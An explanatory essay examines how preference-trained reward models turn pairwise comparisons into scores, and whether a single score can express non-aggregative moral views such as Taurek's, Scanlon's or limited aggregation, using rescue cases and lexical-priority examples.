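# Can preference-trained reward models represent non-aggregative moral views?

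## How does a reward model learn from comparisons, and what might it be adding up?

A reward model is a program, usually a large neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, and developers of AI assistants fit the reward model to these choices. The developers then adjust the model that writes the responses until its responses score higher. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

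Moral philosophers disagree about whether harms to different people add up. On a simple utilitarian view, if enough people have mild headaches, the headaches are together worse than one death. On non-aggregative views, harms to different people never add up. Limited aggregation lets smaller claims add up only if each is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side. An AI system that gives advice on medicine, rescue or public spending will face choices where these views imply different answers. Whether a reward model, which gives each response a single number, can express a non-aggregative view depends partly on how that number is produced.

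### From comparisons to scores

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. They then train a reward model on pairwise preferences. Finally, they train the policy, the model that produces the responses, to get high scores from the reward model.

For example, a regional emergency service might ask an AI model whether to send its only crew to free a man who will otherwise lose his leg under a fallen machine, or to restore power to 10,000 homes an hour sooner. Response A to this prompt recommends freeing the man, and response B recommends restoring the power. An annotator (a person, or sometimes another AI model) reads both and marks the better one, without giving a score, a reason or any indication of how much better it is. Some annotators rank a longer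 list of responses instead, but developers often break these rankings into pairs, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains.

Getting numbers out of choices takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

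Here $r(A)$ is the score of response A, $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1.1 in A's favor gives $1/(1 + 0.333)$, or about 75%. Each additional 1.1 triples the odds, so a gap of 2.2 gives 90% and a gap of 3.3 gives 96%. Only the gap affects the probability, so scores of 5.1 and 4.0 give the same result as scores of 1.1 and 0. A score of zero therefore does not mean that a response is neutral, and a negative score does not mean that it is bad.

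Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers do this by minimising a loss, a measure of how badly the scores predict the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y^+) - r(x,\,y^-))}\Big)$$

The sum runs over all comparisons. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred, and $y^-$ is the one the annotator rejected. Suppose that 75 of 100 annotators choose A, to free the man, and 25 choose B. If A and B have the same score, the average loss per comparison is 0.69. If A scores 1.1 higher, each of the 75 choices for A contributes 0.29 and each of the 25 choices for B contributes 1.39, for an average of 0.56. If the gap widens to 3, each choice for A contributes 0.05 but each choice for B contributes 3.05, and the average rises to 0.80. The average loss is lowest at a gap of $\log 3$, about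 1.1, which reproduces the 75–25 split.

The fitted gap reflects how often annotators choose A over B, with no separate measure of how much is at stake. A 75–25 split over where to place a comma produces the same gap of 1.1 as a 75–25 split over whether a man loses his leg. The gap is also the same whether the split comes from a hundred annotators who all waver or from a firm majority and a firm minority. Standard practice, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared judgment.

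The example also simplifies by letting each response have whatever score fits best. A real reward model is a network that uses the same parameters for all prompts, and developers fit those parameters to a sparse set of labelled pairs. Halpern and colleagues list three ways the network then has to generalise: to responses that nobody compared, to prompts outside the training set, and from the sampled annotators to everyone else. If the labelled rescue cases involve ten people or a hundred, the score for a case with ten million is an extrapolation.

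The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences are transitive. If annotators tend to prefer A to B and B to C, the model must predict that they tend to prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi report that real preferences break this pattern. When they do, the fitting procedure still gives each response a single score.

### From scores to behaviour

The policy comes next. In the notation of Raheja and Pochhi, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

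$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the policy's average score over the training prompts and the responses it samples for them. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model that training started from. A larger $\beta$ makes this penalty stronger. (Raheja and Pochhi use $\beta$ this way, but Halpern and colleagues write $1/\beta$ instead, so a large $\beta$ in their paper means a weak penalty.) Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgment. As the policy drifts from its starting point, the learned score keeps rising, while the real quality of the responses rises for a time and then declines.

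If training finds the exact optimum, the result has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Suppose the starting model gives only two answers, freeing the man and restoring the power, and gives them equally often, and that the gap between their scores is still 1.1. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy recommends freeing the man 75% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 90% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about 60,000 to 1. With no penalty, the policy always gives the higher-scoring answer. So although a quarter of the annotators disagreed, a policy trained with a weak penalty almost never recommends restoring the power.

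Direct preference optimisation fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the last formula so that a response's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Both methods make the Bradley–Terry assumption (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*). Both also give each response a single score, which in direct preference optimisation is implicit in the policy's probabilities.

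### What the leading laboratories use in 2026

The leading laboratories still use comparisons, but no longer as the only source of scores, and they disclose little about the mixture. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks it gives to crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also says that its later training aims at the values in Claude's constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, a generation behind the current Gemini 4, and lists human-preference data alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. Neither document shows how much of the final behaviour comes from comparisons.

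It is less clear whether OpenAI still uses preference comparisons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains its models to reason through reinforcement learning, and it improved Astra's alignment partly by changing the grading during that training. Grading can mean a preference-based score, an automatic check or a judgment against written criteria. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data from vendors and experienced professionals, as well as users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT. It has no entry for preference comparisons, but the data from vendors or users could well include some.

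The clearest departure comes from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, whose technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training without a conventional reward model. When a program can check the answer, as with code that must pass tests, the reward comes from rules and test cases. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek writes rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good response, and has a language model reason about each response using these criteria before grading it. DeepSeek calls this judge a generative reward model. The same network serves as both judge and policy, and DeepSeek trains it in both roles together. DeepSeek reports needing only a small set of human annotations.

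Some rubrics are themselves learned from comparisons, however. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes training a model to write a rubric for each research question. Each report's score is the weighted average of its ratings on the rubric's items, and the model earns a reward when the report that human annotators preferred scores higher than the one they rejected. The comparisons therefore shape the criteria for judging reports. Whether the score comes from a Bradley–Terry fit or from a judge with a rubric, the policy still trains on a grade for each response, so the question of what a single number can express applies to both methods. The question of what gets lost in learning from comparisons matters less for a laboratory that trains as DeepSeek does.

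### Three things called aggregation

Calling a reward model "aggregative" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three. Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option into one evaluation. Social aggregation combines different people's judgments or preferences into one collective choice. Uncertainty aggregation weights evaluations by probability and adds them up, both across possible outcomes and across moral theories that might be correct.

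Interpersonal aggregation sums the moral weight of what happens to different people. Another kind of value aggregation weighs unlike values against each other. Baum and Slavkovik illustrate it with a content moderator that must decide whether to remove the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl". Removing the photograph counts as good on one feature, because it shows a naked child, and bad on another, because it is a historical document. Leaving it up counts as bad on the first feature, good on the second, and good on a third, because the photograph is in the public domain. If the moderator adds up the favourable marks, leaving it up wins by two to one. If the moderator instead judges each option by its single most decisive feature, which involves no adding, the same inputs can make both options bad and equally ranked.

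Baum and Slavkovik's formal definition of value aggregation is stricter than that example suggests. It requires that adding another morally positive value to the list always raises the total. Someone who thinks that saving five people is no better than saving one will reject this requirement. They name the philosopher John Taurek as the best-known challenger of aggregating values at all, and they defend the requirement as a minimal condition for any method that does combine them.

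In the emergency service example, interpersonal aggregation concerns whether 10,000 households' lost hours add up to something that can weigh against the loss of one man's leg. Annotator aggregation, the form of social aggregation at work in a reward model, concerns how 75 votes for one response and 25 for the other become a reward gap of 1.1. Uncertainty aggregation would also be involved if the crew had only a 30% chance of reaching the man in time.

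Non-aggregative views and their rivals disagree about interpersonal aggregation, which means adding up harms and benefits across people. The Bradley–Terry loss adds up prediction errors over comparisons, and neither the loss nor the formula adds up anything across people affected by a choice. Of the 75 annotators who chose to free the man, some may have done that sum and found that a leg outweighs 10,000 hours without power, though not 10 million. Others may think that no number of such hours could count against a leg. Both groups give this pair of responses the same label, and their labels would differ only on prompts with larger numbers.

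Pooling annotators can nevertheless introduce an interpersonal sum that nobody chose. Suppose the annotators are the residents, and each picks the response that is better for her own household. The 10,000 households without power choose B, and the man under the machine chooses A. The best-fitting gap is then about 9.2 in favour of B, and the man's leg counts for exactly as much as one household's hour of electricity. This is an extreme case of Baum and Slavkovik's general point that handing a moral question to a procedure that combines people's preferences moves the moral aggregation elsewhere, often out of sight, rather than removing it. Annotators who judge impartially do not introduce a sum in this way, although pooling has other effects on minority moral views.

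Aggregation can also enter through comparisons that involve risk. Suppose a headache tablet carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. An annotator may well prefer a response that recommends the tablet to one that warns against it, since people accept risks of that size for small comforts every day. If the policy learns to recommend the tablet and a million people follow that advice, the expected result is one death and a million relieved headaches. The same annotator might have refused to sacrifice one known person's life to relieve a million headaches. Philosophers disagree about whether the two cases are morally the same, but a score that weighs each person's risk by its expected value treats them the same.

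The training objective also averages over prompts. At the ideal optimum this is harmless, because each prompt gets its own best distribution of responses. But real policies are networks that share parameters across prompts, so an adjustment that badly lowers the score on one prompt can still raise the average if it slightly improves the scores on thousands of others. When those prompts come from different people, training trades one person's large loss against many people's small gains, even though no annotator compared the two.

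## What do people who deny that harms add up believe?

Two rescue cases are central to the debate about whether harms to different people add up. In one, the tide is rising around two rocks, with one stranger on the first and five on the second. A rescuer with a boat can reach only one rock before the water covers both. Most people say the rescuer should go to the five.

The other case comes from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An engineer at a television station lies trapped under equipment that has crushed his hand and is giving him very painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. Millions of people are watching a World Cup match that will last another hour, and his injury will not get worse if his colleagues wait. Most people say his colleagues should free him at once, however many viewers there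 are.

Someone who adds up harms can easily explain why the rescuer should go to the five, but has trouble explaining why we should help the engineer. With enough viewers, the lost minutes of football add up to more harm than an hour of one man's pain. Someone who never adds up harms can easily explain why we should help the engineer, but has trouble explaining why the rescuer should go to the five.

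### Taurek's argument

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, gave the best-known argument against adding. In his version of the one-or-five case, he owns a supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it to survive, and five other people need a fifth of it each. The core of the argument runs as follows:

1. An outcome is worse for somebody. David's death is worse for David, and the deaths of the five are worse for each of the five. Taurek rejects the further claim that the five deaths are simply worse, from no one's point of view in particular.
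2. A loss matters because of what it means to the person who suffers it. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five rather than one, because the five together are worth five times as much to him. A stranger's arm matters to him only because the stranger will miss it.
3. Nobody suffers the total. Each of the five loses one life, and none of them loses more because four others die too. In the same way, many people's minor headaches do not give anyone a migraine.
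4. So there is no greater loss on the side of the five that could oblige him to save them.

Taurek would toss a coin, and he would still toss it if there were fifty people on the other side.

Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek thinks another person may do on David's behalf what David may do for himself, as long as that person has no special obligation to the five.

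Denying that harms add up does not by itself rank the available actions, as Taurek's position shows. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) describes a rule that seems to follow from his argument, called pairwise comparison, under which one compares the people involved two at a time and makes the largest loss to any one person as small as possible. It also discusses why Taurek did not adopt this rule. He calls such comparisons natural, but says he is not arguing that one ought to spare a person simply because her pain is greater. He even thinks it is permissible for him to save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life. His premises therefore remove one reason for keeping the match on the air, the viewers' total loss, without creating a duty to free the engineer.

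Taurek accepts that numbers can matter in practice. He considers a Coast Guard captain who can rescue either many people at the north end of an island or a few at the south end. If the islanders paid for the ship together, and none of them knew where they would be in an emergency, each would have a selfish reason to agree to a policy of saving the most people, since it gives everyone the best chance of rescue. The captain should then sail north, because everyone could have agreed to that policy. This justification fails if the islanders already know that most of them live in the north, because the southerners would be paying the same for a worse chance. An AI system that advises a public emergency service is more like the captain than like a private person deciding who gets their drug, so even someone who agrees with Taurek might want it to favor saving more people.

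### What his critics replied

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejected the ownership argument first. He held that David may favour his own life because it is his own, and called such permissions agent-relative, meaning they belong to a particular person and do not pass to bystanders. Most people think that they may relieve their own minor pain before a stranger's agony. If that permission passed to bystanders, as Taurek assumes, a bystander would have no duty to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain, even when helping either would require no sacrifice. That is hard to accept.

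Parfit then turned to the claim that nobody suffers the total. A person can reasonably judge that fifty headaches over her lifetime would involve more suffering than a single migraine, although she never feels all fifty at once. Taurek does not object to this, and he is also willing to compare one person's pain with another's. Parfit argues that fifty similar headaches in fifty different people therefore involve about as much suffering as fifty in one person. Like Taurek, C. S. Lewis had claimed that when two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, nobody in the room feels a pain twice as bad. Parfit answers that if suffering adds up only when one person feels it all, someone could equally demand that she feel it all at one moment, and then even the suffering in a long illness would not add up.

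This reply works against the claim that suffering in different people cannot add up to more suffering, but not against the moral claim that more suffering in more people does not matter more. Parfit thinks the moral claim is Taurek's real view, and points out that it makes harm to one person just as bad as the same harm to a million. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, finds the view baffling for a related reason: Taurek grants that more is better for trinkets and for pleasures within one life, but denies that two happy lives are better than one. Parfit ends by using the idea of equality against Taurek, arguing that more people count for more because each counts for one, and that saving the larger number gives each person equal weight.

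Course notes from Pomona College summarise Jonathan Glover's objection to Taurek. If Charlie is alone on a rock and nobody else is in danger, Taurek agrees that a rescuer must save him, so one person counts for more than none. But if Able and Baker are on another rock, Taurek gives the two rocks equal chances, so the second person on that rock seems to count for nothing. The notes suggest Taurek would answer that people's value does not add, so nobody should expect this arithmetic to work. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, traces the dispute to Taurek's distinction between losses *to* persons, which Taurek thinks do not sum, and losses *of* persons, which he refuses to consider because that would treat people like objects. Sanders concludes that the numbers are always relevant and may sometimes decide the matter.

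Parfit also describes a position between Taurek's view and the view that totals decide what people should do. On this position, harms add up when people judge how bad an outcome is, but the sum does not decide how anyone should act. Someone can believe that a million people's minor pains are a worse outcome than one person's agony, and still believe that the person in agony has the more urgent claim on a rescuer. So an annotator who prefers the response that frees the engineer may still believe that the viewers' losses add up.

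### Scanlon's restriction to individual reasons

Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, gives a rule for deciding whether an act is wrong, whereas Taurek mainly argues against adding up harms. Scanlon wrote in his 1998 book, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. To judge an act, we therefore ask who could object to a principle that permits it, and how strong the objection is.

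On Scanlon's view, as Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, a person can object to a principle only because of how it affects her, not because it affects many people at once or makes the world worse in some impersonal way. This restriction is meant to protect individuals from being sacrificed for the general good. Scanlon also compares people's objections, so it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

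Under this method, the engineer can object to a principle that lets his colleagues wait, because he would suffer an hour of severe pain. If the principle instead requires his colleagues to free him now, each viewer can object to missing fifteen minutes of football. No viewer can add her neighbour's objection to her own, so the engineer's objection is compared with each of the million weak ones separately, and the result would be the same with a billion viewers.

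The restriction still allows addition within a single life. Scanlon (2025) gives the example of pollution in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*. One polluting act may shorten a person's life by less than a minute, but if many people do the same, the losses add up for that person. Scanlon calls this intrapersonal aggregation. By the same reasoning, a viewer whose broadcasts went off the air every night would have a stronger objection than one who missed part of a single match.

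In the one-or-five case, everyone's objection is equally strong. Comparing the objections in pairs gives a tie, so in 1998 Scanlon needed a separate tie-breaking argument to conclude that the rescuer should save the five.

In the 2025 paper, Scanlon writes that he was wrong to bar interpersonal aggregation altogether. He still holds that only a person's own reasons can justify her in rejecting a principle. But he now thinks she must compare her reason with everyone's opposing reasons, not just the strongest one, and that for her these add up. Scanlon compares her to a father deciding whether to leave work early. His wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice, and together these may be enough reason for him to go home.

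This change makes the engineer's case harder, because the interests of millions of viewers now have to be considered together. Scanlon answers that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. The viewers' enjoyment and their number are relevant when the broadcaster is choosing a time for routine maintenance, but not when a man is in great pain. Relevance depends partly on how much is at stake and partly on how the people are related. The broadcaster has an obligation to the viewers because it has led them to expect an uninterrupted match and may have taken money for it, but Scanlon thinks the engineer's pain cancels that obligation. He admits that he has no general account of relevance and that judging it is broadly a moral question. He reaches the same verdict on the engineer as in 1998, but for a different reason.

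### The middle position

Most people who reject full aggregation still accept aggregation in some cases. Many people judge that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but that we should save one person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014) starts from these two judgments in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*

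Anyone who adds up all harms has to give up the judgment about minor harms, since enough of them would outweigh a death, and the judgment about the bedridden conflicts with always siding with the person who has the most to lose. Voorhoeve defends limited aggregation, which keeps both judgments because being bedridden for life is close enough to death to count against it, while a very minor harm is not. Limited aggregation also gives the popular answer in both rescue cases. The five people's claims all count because each is as strong as the one person's, while the viewers' claims are too weak to count against the engineer's.

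The philosopher Patrick Wu's *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* raises a problem for this middle position. Wu imagines that a stagehand collapses just before an opera, and helping her will delay the show by a few minutes for a googol viewers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before deciding what to do, Wu asks how much the delay would matter if nobody were hurt and a careless stage manager had caused it.

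Wu finds it hard to believe that how much the delay matters depends on the alternatives, since a leak under the sink matters more than a wobbly table whatever it would cost to fix either. If the delay matters enormously, then most people's intuition about it is badly wrong, and it is unclear why anyone should trust their intuition about the stagehand. If it matters very little, then the viewers' losses don't add up even when there is no stronger claim to exclude them. Wu concludes that harms either always add up or never do, and prefers the view that they never do.

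A defender of limited aggregation can use Parfit's distinction between how bad an outcome is and how urgent a claim is. The delay could then be an enormously bad outcome even though no single viewer has a claim that competes with the stagehand's. Wu's challenge still weakens the support for limited aggregation, which comes mostly from intuitions about cases like these.

### What counts as adding up

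A rule can aggregate harms without explicitly adding them. Suppose one person stands to lose 10 units and three others stand to lose 4 each. Someone who adds the losses compares 10 with 12 and helps the three. Someone else could subtract 4 from 10 twice, leaving 2, and help the three because 2 is less than the third person's loss of 4. The second person has done the same calculation in a different order.

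Wu therefore proposes a test that looks at the kinds of comparison a theory uses. A theory does not aggregate if it relies only on:

- comparisons between people, such as "Ann stands to lose more than Ben";
- comparisons between two differences, such as "Ann's loss exceeds Ben's by more than Cara's exceeds Dan's";
- logical combinations of these, such as "Ann stands to lose more than Ben and less than Cara".

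A theory that passes Wu's test cannot sum people's losses. It also cannot use repeated subtraction, which means taking the difference between two people's losses and then subtracting a third person's loss. Wu offers the test as a sufficient condition for a theory to be non-aggregative, so a theory that fails does not necessarily aggregate.

Wu defends the line with everyday examples of properties that come in degrees but do not sum. If one person runs the hundred metres in 20 seconds, another in 19 and Usain Bolt in 9, Bolt is a much better sprinter than either. But there is no answer to how many ordinary runners it would take to have more sprinting ability than Bolt, because their abilities do not combine. Curiosity works the same way. The logician Kurt Gödel, apparently called Mr. Why as a child because he asked so many questions, may have been far more curious than Wu's sister, and she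 a little more curious than Wu. We can say that the gap between Gödel and the sister is wider than the gap between the sister and Wu, but we cannot say how much more curious the first gap is than Wu, because a gap is not something that can be curious. Repeated subtraction requires this kind of comparison.

Wu thinks that the moral importance of what happens to a person depends in complex ways on that person's point of view, and so is more like curiosity than like weight, which plainly adds up. The analogy is suggestive, but Wu does not treat it as decisive. Someone who believes that harms add up can reply that pain and years of life, like weight, come in amounts that can be added.

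A rule can add things up and still pass the test for being non-aggregative. Wu gives the deliberately silly example of a rule that one should always help the heaviest group. It adds up people's weights but not the moral importance of what happens to them, so it is non-aggregative. A rule that counts how many people an action helps can also pass. Aggregative and non-aggregative approaches can disagree only when at least three people are involved, because in a choice between two people, helping whoever stands to lose more also minimizes the total loss.

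Bradley–Terry scores have a structure like the one Wu allows, because only the differences between them are meaningful. But each score is assigned to a response, not a person, so the similarity doesn't establish how different people's losses affect a score.

Maximin compares outcomes without summing welfare. It gives each outcome a single number, the welfare of the worst-off person, and favours the outcome with the higher number. Suppose that one policy leaves three people with welfare levels of 2, 9 and 9, and another leaves them with 3, 4 and 4. The totals are 20 and 11, but maximin favours the second policy because 3 is more than 2. Wu uses a version of maximin to show that a view can reject sums without giving anyone rights. In the one-or-five case, somebody dies whatever the rescuer does, so maximin gives a tie if the dead count as equally badly off.

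Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, sorts the main theories by whether enough headaches, or enough cases of paraplegia, could outweigh a death. Utilitarians think both could, as do prioritarians, who give extra weight to people who are worse off but still add up the results. Maximin implies that neither could, and limited aggregation implies that only the paraplegia could.

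Many people agree that we should spare one person a great harm rather than spare any number of people much smaller harms. Taurek could explain this by saying that harms to different people do not sum. Parfit suggests that people may instead be following maximin, which gives priority to whoever would be worst off. To separate the two explanations, he asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from blindness, or save any number of blind people from arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but anyone we didn't help would end up with both conditions, so the one person would be no worse off than each of the others. Anyone who thinks it could be right to help the many in this case was relying on priority for the worst off in the first, and need not deny that harms sum.

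### The case for adding up

Parfit's strongest argument for adding up harms starts with one person, who would rather have one day of agony than a thousand days of lesser pain because the thousand days would be worse for him. If those days are worse than the agony when one person has them all, it is hard to see why no number of them could be worse when they are spread across different people. A non-aggregationist can answer that a person who accepts pain now to avoid more pain later gets the benefit himself, while the engineer gets nothing from the viewers' enjoyment. John Rawls accused utilitarians of ignoring this difference between persons. The answer explains why we cannot treat the two cases as obviously alike, but it does not show that harms to different people cannot be added up.

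Another argument, which Wu cites from the philosopher John Broome, is that nobody has an intuitive grasp of numbers in the billions, so nobody should trust their intuitions about what happens to so many people as evidence. Wu's example is that people asked to picture a trillion grains of sand and then a googol grains picture much the same thing. If 100 million viewers each miss fifteen minutes, they miss about 2,850 years of viewing between them, which a person who simply imagines "a lot of viewers" has not taken in. A non-aggregationist will say that this total already assumes that losses add up, when no viewer misses more than fifteen minutes.

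The objection from large numbers supports adding up harms only indirectly. It removes a reason for thinking that the engineer must be freed however many viewers there are, so the choice between the views has to be made on theoretical grounds. But it applies to the cases where non-aggregative views most need support. With a few dozen viewers, someone who adds up harms will also free the engineer. The views give different answers only when there are many more viewers, which is also when intuitions are least reliable.

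Institutions already add up harms. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2022), the fairness principles that people most often use to set health care priorities allow enough cases of a very minor condition, such as toenail fungus, to outweigh one person's early death. This doesn't show that adding up harms is right, but it means that a non-aggregative view would require many existing decisions to change.

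The most damaging argument against the view that harms don't add up connects a death to a headache by small steps. Most people would accept that saving enough people from complete paralysis can be more important than saving one person from death. Saving enough people from a slightly less severe disability can then be more important than saving that group from paralysis, and so on down to mild headaches. Suppose there are twenty steps and each needs ten times as many people as the one before, so that the last involves $10^{20}$ people, more than ten billion times the number alive. If every step is right and "more important than" carries over from one step to the next, then sparing that many people a mild headache is more important than saving a life.

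Someone who always sides with the strongest individual claim can reject the first step. They must then save one person from a harm rather than any number of people from slightly smaller harms, which Parfit expects few people to accept. Someone else might accept the early steps and reject a later one. They must then hold that, for some pair of harms that barely differ in severity, no number of the lesser can outweigh one of the greater. The remaining option is to accept every step but deny that together they imply the conclusion, so that each group's claims outweigh those of the group before it but the headaches never outweigh the death. Limited aggregation can lead to this pattern, because a claim that is too weak to count against a death may still count against a slightly stronger claim. A reward model cannot reproduce the pattern, because fixed scores always put the responses in a single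 order.

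## Can one score put a life above any number of small harms?

Suppose the trapped engineer is in more danger than in Scanlon's story, and will die unless his colleagues switch off the transmitter. Many people would say that saving his life matters more than sparing any number of viewers an interruption. A sum of harms can't express this view, because enough small harms always add up to more than one large one, but a score doesn't have to be a sum. Maximin, for example, gives each outcome one number without adding one person's welfare to another's.

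### Which rankings can numbers express?

A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of options, even if only to call them equal. Numbers can express any complete and transitive ranking of countably many options, meaning options that someone could write in a list, even an endless one. To find the numbers, write the list as $a_1, a_2, a_3, \ldots$ and give each option $a$ the number

$$u(a) = \sum_{k\,:\,a \succ a_k} 2^{-k}$$

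An option's score is a sum that adds 1/2 if the option outranks the first option on the list, 1/4 if it outranks the second, 1/8 if it outranks the third, and so on. If A outranks B, A gets the larger number because it outranks B and, by transitivity, everything that B outranks. Tied options outrank exactly the same others, so they get the same number. The terms in the sum stand for options, not for people or harms.

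If an annotator's ranking of the possible text responses to a prompt is complete and transitive, some set of scores matches it, whatever she thinks about weighing one life against many small harms. This is because text responses are countable. Each is a finite string of characters, so someone could list all the strings of one character, then all those of two, and so on. Some versions of limited aggregation produce preference cycles, which are not transitive, so the result doesn't cover them.

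When options vary continuously, some rankings cannot be represented by a single numerical score. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard example in 1954. Each option is a pair of real numbers $(x, y)$, where, for instance, $x$ is how much an action helps the engineer and $y$ is how much football the viewers see. The pair with the larger $x$ always ranks higher, and $y$ counts only when the $x$ values are tied, an ordering called lexical priority.

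Suppose some function $u$ expressed this ranking. For every $x$, $u(x, 1)$ would be larger than $u(x, 0)$, and the gap between them would contain a fraction, as every gap on the number line does. The gaps for different values of $x$ cannot overlap, because a pair with a larger $x$ outranks every pair with a smaller one. Each real number $x$ would therefore have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so $u$ cannot exist. The obstacle is the order. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a square has as many points as a line, yet no mapping of a lexically ordered square onto a line preserves the order.

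A single score can put lives first despite Debreu's example, because lives come in whole numbers. If an option saves $k$ lives and spares $n$ viewers, the score $k + 1 - 2^{-n}$ ranks options by lives and uses viewers only to break ties. The viewers' part, $1 - 2^{-n}$, is always less than 1, so no number of spared viewers can outweigh one life.

### A score with a ceiling

A simpler version is enough for the engineer. Let sparing $n$ viewers score $1 - 2^{-n}$ and let saving the engineer score 2. Sparing one viewer then scores 0.5, sparing two scores 0.75 and sparing ten scores 0.999. No number of viewers reaches 1, so no number of viewers outweighs the engineer. (The standard 64-bit format for numbers rounds $1 - 2^{-n}$ to exactly 1 once $n$ reaches 54, so a real program would treat 54 viewers and 54 million as a tie. A curve that flattens more slowly, such as $n/(n+1)$, avoids this.)

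Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes the same approach using headaches. One headache has a value of −1, two have −1.5, three have −1.75, and a death has −2, which no number of headaches reaches. Smith credits the approach to Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, but objects that it values different people's wellbeing differently. In the engineer's case, the first viewer adds 0.5 to the score and the tenth adds about 0.001, although both would miss the same fifteen minutes. A developer who only wants the right verdicts can answer that the score need not measure wellbeing, but matching someone's verdicts may not be enough to capture their view.

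But the unequal treatment can also change verdicts. Suppose a tablet will cure Ann's headache but carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing her, and that headaches follow the same curve as the viewers. The risk lowers the score by 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. If nobody else has had relief, curing Ann adds 0.5, so she should take the tablet. If ten strangers have already had relief, curing her adds only 0.0005, so she should not. Yet the strangers' relief seems irrelevant to her choice. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, shows that, given modest further assumptions, nobody can hold both that one good is better than any amount of another and that people whom a choice does not affect are irrelevant to it.

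The argument that leads from a death to a headache by small steps also applies to a score with a ceiling. Such a score is incompatible with at least one of the steps, but rejecting a step can take a weaker claim than it first appears to require. Knutsson (2016) distinguishes strong lexicality, on which any amount of one bad is worse than any amount of another, from weak lexicality, on which some amount of the first is worse than any amount of the second.

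Suppose there are twenty-one levels of harm, from headache to death, and each has its own ceiling, rising in steps of 0.05 from 1 for headaches to 2 for deaths. Sparing $n$ people a harm scores that harm's ceiling times $1 - 2^{-n}$. Preventing one death then scores 1, which preventing any number of headaches never reaches. Sparing two people the harm just below death scores about 1.46, so it outweighs preventing one death, as most people would expect. But sparing five people the harm just above a headache scores about 1.02, so it outweighs sparing any number of people a headache.

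At every step in this ranking, a handful of cases of one harm outweighs any number of cases of the next, slightly lesser harm, a relation called weak lexicality. The ranking therefore avoids a sharp break at which a single case would outweigh any number of cases of a harm almost as bad. Knutsson reports that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius finds even weak lexicality between neighbouring harms implausible, whereas Wlodek Rabinowicz is not worried by it.

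### When the rescue might fail

Now suppose that switching off the transmitter no longer saves the engineer for certain but gives him a 40% chance of survival. If a successful rescue scores 2 and a failed one scores 0, attempting the rescue has an expected score of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Leaving the transmitter on is certain to spare the viewers an interruption to their football, which scores 0.75 for two viewers and 0.875 for three, so sparing three viewers scores higher than a 40% chance of saving a life.

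Giving the life a larger score lowers the chance of success below which this happens, but never to zero. If saving the engineer scores $M$, an attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ beats every number of viewers only when $pM$ is at least 1. If $pM$ is smaller, some finite number of viewers outweighs the attempt. The attempt therefore needs a 50% chance of success when $M = 2$, a 0.1% chance when $M = 1{,}000$, and a one-in-a-million chance when $M$ is a million.

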